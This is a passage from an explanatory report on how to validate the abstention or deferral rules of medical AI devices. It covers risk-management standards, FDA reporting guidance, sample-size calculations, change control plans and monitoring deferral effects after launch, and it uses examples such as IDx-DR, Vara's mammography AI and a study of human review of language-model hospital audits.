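PRAIM also doesn't show whether it was wise to leave 42% of mammograms unmarked, because it compared radiologists using Vara's viewer with radiologists using no AI, not with radiologists using a viewer that marked every case.

### Fixed cut-offs in use, and no gate trained on clinicians

| System | Abstains when | How developers set the rule | What happens next | Errors among accepted cases |
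|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Photographs fail a quality check | Locked before the trial | New photographs, then "insufficient image quality" | Reported: 25 missed and 65 false alarms among 819 people |
| COMPOSER | Data look unlike both stored collections | Cut-off of 0.05 | Probably no alert, and another try an hour later | No separate figures in the hospital study |
| Vara's AI, 2022 simulation | Score falls between two cut-offs | Set on earlier mammograms, then frozen | A radiologist decides | AUROC only |
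| Vara MG in PRAIM | Score falls between two cut-offs | Calibrated on earlier mammograms | Two radiologists read it, as they do every mammogram | Cancers that radiologists found among "normal" mammograms |

All three systems in use apply the same rules to every patient. None has a gate that learned when a clinician would do better than the model. CoDoC, whose deferral band does take clinicians into account, has results only from stored cases. Three systems are too few to show that no hospital uses a learned gate, and fixed thresholds aren't safer just because they are popular with developers. Developers may choose them partly because they can set a cut-off without collecting clinicians' opinions on thousands of cases.

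A system with fixed cut-offs can also change when its model is updated. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and if a new model scores the same mammograms differently, the system will accept different women at the old cut-offs.

The three systems differ most in how much harm a wrong abstention would do. Two radiologists still read a mammogram that Vara leaves unmarked, and a patient for whom COMPOSER abstains is still in an emergency department with nurses nearby. But the man with the cataract, whom IDx-DR could not screen, may be sent home from an office that has no eye specialist. Both IDx-DR studies obtained an independent diagnosis for patients the system refused, but the trial had only 33 of them.

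## What it takes to validate an abstention mechanism

A manufacturer needs independent diagnoses of the patients its device defers, as in the IDx-DR trial, whenever abstention is part of its safety case. Suppose a device would misdiagnose 12% of patients without abstention, which is too many, but the manufacturer argues that it is safe because it defers most of those patients. That argument depends on the gate, meaning any rule, fixed or learned, that decides which cases to defer. If the gate doesn't work, the device is at least as unsafe as it would be without one.

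### The gate as a risk control

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and the EU recognises it in support of its Medical Device Regulation. It treats a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (van Vroonhoven, 2022, *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*). A risk control reduces a risk to a specified level or keeps it there, and the residual risk is what remains. The manufacturer must write down in advance which risks are acceptable and plan how to verify that each control is in place and effective. The standard also covers monitoring the controls' effectiveness, according to AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019).

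For a retinal screening system, the manufacturer's record might look like this (the cut-off is invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong "no disease" result |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with retinopathy goes home with advice to return in 12 months |
| Harm | Loss of sight |
| Risk control | The system defers when its confidence is below 0.80 |
| Evidence that the control is in place | Every case below 0.80 reaches a named clinician |
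| Evidence that it is effective | Errors among accepted and deferred patients stay within set limits |
| Residual risk | Wrong results with confidence of 0.80 or more, and clinicians' mistakes |

Software tests can show that the control is in place, as Gárate and colleagues' test of their antibiotic system did, but showing that it is effective requires patients with known diagnoses.

The UK National Health Service's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 similarly require a log of hazards, controls and supporting evidence, as well as monitoring after launch. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) argues that these standards assume software with predictable logic and don't define what evidence an AI system needs.

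A gate can fail through missed deferrals or needless ones, and the manufacturer has to set a limit on each.

Comparing the gate with random deferral also helps, because a gate that does no better only reduces how often the device is used. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, deferring 300 patients with the 0.80 cut-off caught 85 errors, whereas deferring 300 at random would have caught about 36.

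### Fix the rule before the test

A cut-off usually does better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, because developers chose it partly for chance success on those cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much this matters. READY is a procedure from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use with a given amount of human review.

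The researchers applied it to 16 language-model systems that audit hospital records. In one kind of case, the system has to work out whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict and a confidence, and a person reviews the verdict if the confidence is below a cut-off. The test went as follows:

1. Split 750 cases at random into two halves.
2. On one half, find the cut-off that sends the fewest cases to review while the system and reviewers together meet an accuracy target.
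3. Freeze the cut-off and apply it to the other half.
4. Pass the system only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the team's accuracy reaches the target.

Across a range of targets, only 46% of the cut-offs that just met the target on the first half passed on the second. When the researchers required five percentage points to spare on the first half, 95% passed. If a rule fails, developers need to test any adjusted version on new cases, because the original test cases have now influenced the choice.

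The next table shows five of the systems at a target of 76%. The researchers assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still pass.

| System | Sent to review | Team accuracy | Lower bound | Result | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails | None is enough |
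| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Passes | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Passes | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Passes | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Passes by reviewing everything | 76.0% |

GLM-5.2 needed the least review of all 16 systems and was the only one to fail. Even perfect reviewers would raise its lower bound only to about 74%, because they would see so few of its cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, none of which gave a usable cut-off, so people had to review every case. Its 90% is the accuracy the researchers assumed for the reviewers.

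A system with a low deferral rate may be accurate, or it may fail to defer cases it gets wrong. A high rate may reflect caution or uninformative confidence estimates. Accuracy without review doesn't show how much review a system needs either. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review (72.5% and 72.8%), but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews to pass.

A target of 76% is far too low for most diagnoses. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the test than as evidence that any of these systems is ready for use with patients.

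### Count every patient

Manufacturers can make a device look more accurate by leaving out the patients it deferred. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is non-binding and covers tests with a positive or negative result, advises against this. The agency warns that if a test can also return unclear results, ignoring them will probably bias the estimates of performance. It suggests, as one option, calculating accuracy twice, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative.

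FDA also asks how many people the researchers planned to test, how many they tested, how many they analysed and how many they left out. It asks for the number of ambiguous results separately for people with and without the condition. For an abstaining system, the count for people with the condition shows how many sick patients got no result.

STARD 2015, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to report how they handled indeterminate results but doesn't prescribe a method. For some tests, up to 40% of results are indeterminate, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*. It gives the example of a study that counted every such result as an error, so an indeterminate result in a patient with appendicitis became a negative one. Shinkins (2013) found that studies of test accuracy often overlook inconclusive results.

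An example in the FDA guidance can show the size of the effect. A test detects 44 of 51 people with a condition and clears 168 of 169 people without it. Suppose the manufacturer adds a gate that defers 20 of the 220 people. Ten of the 20 have the condition, including six of the seven whom the test would have missed. The other ten do not have it, and the test would have cleared them.

| How the study counts the 20 deferred people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
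|---|---|---|
| No gate, everyone gets a result | 44/51 (86.3%) | 168/169 (99.4%) |
| Leaves them out | 40/41 (97.6%) | 158/159 (99.4%) |
| As positive | 50/51 (98.0%) | 158/169 (93.5%) |
| As negative | 40/51 (78.4%) | 168/169 (99.4%) |

Leaving out the deferred people raises sensitivity by 11 points but hides the added false alarms or missed disease shown in the other two rows.

The most accurate row depends on what happens to deferred patients. If a clinic sends all of them to a specialist, it makes sense to count them as positive. If staff treat "indeterminate" like "low risk", as may have happened with COMPOSER, deferred patients should count as negative. IDx-DR refused ten patients who had retinopathy. Including them changes the unadjusted sensitivity from 87% to 88% if all ten went on to a specialist, or to 83% if none did.

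It is best to replace the assumption with clinicians' actual decisions. If clinicians were right about eight of the ten deferred people who have the condition and nine of the ten who don't, the team's sensitivity would be 94.1% and its specificity 98.8%.

### Check the cases nobody questioned

A study can also miss errors if it rechecks only the cases where the first reader disagrees with the system, because the two may agree and both be wrong. In Utah's pilot, the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements.

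If confirming every diagnosis is impractical, the guidance allows researchers to confirm all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose a clinician re-reads 1,000 accepted cases and disagrees with the system on 40. Biopsies show that the system was wrong in 20 of those, which suggests an error rate of 2%. The researchers then biopsy a random 100 of the 960 agreements and find one more error. This suggests about ten errors among all 960, so the estimated error rate rises to about 3%.

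### Report errors by condition, group and site

An average error rate can hide harm to patients with rare conditions, as the intensive-care results of Lechuga López and colleagues suggest. FDA recommends reporting results separately for each clinical site and relevant patient group, with fractions as well as percentages. The fractions matter because a small group can have no errors by chance. If a system accepts 12 patients with a rare condition and its predictions for all 12 are correct, its true error rate for that condition could still be as high as 22%.

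The guidance also warns against testing a device only on very healthy and very sick people, which leaves out the cases in between that are usually hardest to diagnose. Leaving them out makes an abstaining system's accuracy look too high. It also makes coverage look too high, because the system would have deferred many of the missing cases.

Patients from the same hospital resemble each other, since they share scanners and staff. Five hundred patients from one hospital provide much more information about that hospital than about another. Chatrath and colleagues therefore say that if a claim is meant to hold for new sites, the confidence bound has to treat each site as a unit.

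### Measure clinicians on deferred cases

The READY test assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time and could not check this. The assumption matters much more for some systems than others. GPT-5.5 would pass as long as reviewers were right on about 66% of the cases it sent them, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna would need them to be right on about 89%.

Chatrath and colleagues suggest that a study measuring reviewers' accuracy should use the lower confidence bound. If clinicians were right about 180 of 200 deferred cases, their measured accuracy would be 90%, but the lower bound would be about 86%, and GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if that bound were used.

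Such a study should use cases the system actually deferred. It should also show clinicians the message they will see in use, given the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. If the device will be used in a busy clinic, the study should test it under those conditions, including the noise and the queue.

### Test the gate on different patients

A gate should also be tested on patients and equipment that were not part of its development. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* argues, without new experiments, that confidence estimates become less reliable for rare and unfamiliar cases, the ones that most need deferral. A similarity check like Coleman's can't fully make up for this, because it misses errors on cases that look familiar.

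A test under distribution shift has to report coverage and errors together. Suppose a system accepts 60% of patients at the hospital that developed it and is wrong on 1% of those it accepts.

| | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 60% | 1% |
| Hospital A | 35% | 1% |
| Hospital B | 60% | 4% |

At hospital A, the gate still protects patients but gives clinicians much more work, which they will notice. At hospital B, the system makes four times as many errors among accepted patients, but the deferral rate hasn't changed, so only confirmed diagnoses would reveal the problem.

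### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of accepted predictions are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ accepted cases would be $0.99^n$. The manufacturer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

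Validation therefore requires 299 accepted cases without an error. At 60% coverage, that means testing about 499 patients. The number accepted will vary by chance, so a careful manufacturer would recruit about 530.

This is the smallest possible test, and a good system can easily fail it. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 299 correct predictions in a row. The manufacturer can decide beforehand to allow one error, but then needs 473 accepted cases.

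The manufacturer may also need to limit the miss rate, meaning the share of accepted patients with the disease whom the system wrongly clears. If 50 of 1,000 accepted patients have the disease and the system misses 10 of them, its miss rate is 20%, but its overall error rate can be as low as 1%.

To show that the miss rate is no more than 1%, the manufacturer needs 299 accepted patients with the disease, and the system must detect all of them. At 5% prevalence and 60% coverage, 3% of the people the manufacturer tests will have the disease and be accepted, so it must test nearly 10,000 people.

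| Claim, with 95% confidence | Accepted cases needed | Patients to test |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of accepted predictions wrong, no errors seen | 299 | 499 |
| The same, one error allowed | 473 | 789 |
| At most 1% of accepted sick patients missed, none seen | 299 with the disease | 9,967 |
| The same, if the system accepts only 30% of sick patients | 299 with the disease | 19,934 |

A gate that defers most sick patients may be safer, but the last row implies that its miss rate takes longer to measure, because fewer sick patients remain among the accepted cases. For such a gate, the manufacturer could instead limit the share of all sick patients, including deferred ones, who are wrongly cleared. This share is more useful for a screening programme, provided that clinicians diagnose the deferred patients correctly.

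### Changing the gate after approval

Hospitals and manufacturers will want to change a gate once it is in use. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and how they might affect safety. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and draft guidance on AI-enabled devices more generally in January 2025.

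A plan like this can easily cover changes to a cut-off. The manufacturer can specify the range of allowed cut-offs and test several values in advance on the same saved predictions. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, testing more values requires more patients. If the manufacturer divides the 5% chance of a wrong pass equally among five cut-offs, it needs 459 accepted cases without an error at the strictest one, instead of the 299 needed for a single cut-off.

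Saved predictions don't show how well clinicians will handle the deferred cases. A stricter cut-off sends them more cases, many of them easier, so the smaller set deferred under a looser cut-off is probably harder. Chatrath and colleagues note that reviewers' accuracy may change with the cut-off for this reason. A plan that lets the cut-off move should include clinicians' results at the strictest and loosest cut-offs it allows.

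Retraining a learned gate is a larger change. The old and new gates may both defer 30% of patients but choose different ones, and the new gate may miss errors that the old one caught. Results for the old gate are weak evidence of how the new one will perform, so the manufacturer has to repeat the whole test on new cases. A change control plan can set out that test in advance, including the pass mark and how the manufacturer will obtain new cases, but it can't describe the new gate's behaviour, which nobody knows until training is finished.

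An update to the diagnostic model can also change which patients the same cut-off accepts. Chatrath and colleagues treat any material change to the system, its tools or the population as a reason to rerun the cases. If only the accuracy target or the cost of review changes, saved results are enough to recalculate the best cut-off, but the new cut-off must still pass on cases that weren't used to choose it.

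### Monitoring when the system's answer is missing

After launch, a hospital can easily check whether deferring still helps if the system stores a hidden prediction for every deferred case. Once the hospital knows the true diagnoses, it compares the clinicians' accuracy on those cases with the accuracy of the hidden predictions.

When a system defers, it may produce no prediction, or the manufacturer may refuse to share the prediction with an auditor. The hospital then has the clinicians' answers for deferred patients and the system's answers for accepted ones. Comparing the two directly would be unfair to the clinicians because deferred patients are usually harder to diagnose.

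Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, solve part of this problem by looking only at patients close to the cut-off. Suppose that each patient has a score $k$, and the system defers when $k$ is at or above a cut-off $\kappa$. Patients just below and just above $\kappa$ are almost alike, but the system diagnoses the former and a clinician the latter. Any sudden jump in accuracy at the cut-off is therefore an estimate of the effect of deferring:

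$$\tau = \lim_{k \to \kappa^+} \Pr(\text{correct} \mid k) \;-\; \lim_{k \to \kappa^-} \Pr(\text{correct} \mid k).$$

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If the system is right about 84% of patients just below the cut-off and clinicians are right about 91% just above it, deferring raises accuracy there by seven percentage points. The hospital could gain by deferring slightly more patients, if clinicians have time. A drop in accuracy across the cut-off would mean the hospital is deferring too many. At the cut-off that gives the highest team accuracy, the difference should be close to zero.

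The method works for a learned gate as well as a fixed threshold, as long as the gate produces a score and the hospital can see at least how that score ranks patients. It assumes that the accuracy of the system and of the clinicians would each change smoothly around the cut-off. This assumption could fail if staff retake a photograph whenever the score is just on the wrong side, since the patients on either side would then differ. Palomba and colleagues say that data can sometimes disprove the assumption but never confirm it.

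They also assume that deferring one patient doesn't affect the result for another. This assumption fails if a long queue makes clinicians hurry, because each deferral then makes their decisions about other deferred patients less accurate.

#### What the tests of the method found

Palomba and colleagues tested the method with seven deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. It worked well on the artificial data. When the system accepted 20% of cases, the jump was −36 percentage points, which correctly indicated that it was deferring too many cases. When it accepted 60%, the jump was +49 points. The human-model team was most accurate when the system accepted between 40% and 50% of cases, as the theory predicts.

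On the real data, many of the jumps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest the test sets were too small, and that people and models may have been about equally accurate near the cut-off. A hospital would have the same difficulty. With 200 patients on each side of the cut-off, a seven-point jump would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13 points, even before allowing for any trend in accuracy near the cut-off.

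Results are much clearer when the system's hidden predictions are available. On one set of chest X-rays with these predictions, people were about 21 points more accurate than the model on the 20% of images it deferred. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. These results don't establish Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral helped men and not women, because the non-significant result may only reflect a small sample, and they don't report a direct test of the difference. The possible difference is still a good reason for a hospital to require a manufacturer to store hidden predictions and break the results down by sex.

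#### Auditing accepted patients

The jump at the cut-off also can't be used to detect confident mistakes, which lie far from it. To find those, a hospital has to check a random sample of accepted patients. If it accepts 600 patients a week and confirms the diagnoses of 5% of them, within ten weeks it will have checked the 299 needed for the smallest version of the original test, so it could repeat that test about five times a year.

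### The objection that this costs too much

A manufacturer could reasonably object that few companies can recruit 10,000 patients to test one part of a device. The problem is worse for rarer diseases. In breast cancer screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, a study would need about 83,000 women to find 299 accepted cancers at 60% coverage. If only the largest companies can afford studies of this size, patients may lose access to useful devices, or manufacturers may sell devices that never abstain because those are cheaper to test.

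FDA says it should consider the least burdensome approach in all areas of device regulation. Its guidance lets a manufacturer use archived cases with known outcomes instead of recruiting every patient, if the archive represents the patients the device will be used on, including unclear cases. At 60% coverage, an archive of about 499 patients with the disease would supply the 299 accepted ones. CoDoC's developers had mammograms from 414 women with cancer for their main test and from 1,198 for tuning. An archive with a higher share of sick patients than an ordinary clinic gives the wrong coverage and deferral rate for that clinic, so the manufacturer has to measure those separately, but a few hundred typical patients would be enough.

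The error limit affects the number of patients needed even more. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes only 59 accepted sick patients without a miss, and ruling out one above 10% takes 29. Radiologists reading alone missed about 13% of cancers in Leibig and colleagues' study, so a limit of 1% would hold the AI to a much higher standard than the people it assists. A sensible limit would depend on how well patients are diagnosed now and how much harm a miss does.

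The evidence required should also depend on what the manufacturer claims. If two radiologists still read every mammogram, as in PRAIM, the gate doesn't decide who gets a human reading, and a smaller study may be enough. If the manufacturer wants clinics to leave the accepted mammograms unread, the gate is the main protection against a missed cancer, so the cost of testing it should count as part of the cost of removing the radiologists.

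For some very rare conditions, even an archive won't contain enough patients. The manufacturer can then say that it hasn't validated the device for those conditions and add a written rule that defers anyone with a known risk of them. Patients whose risk nobody has recognised would still get a prediction, and the manufacturer should tell clinicians this on the label.
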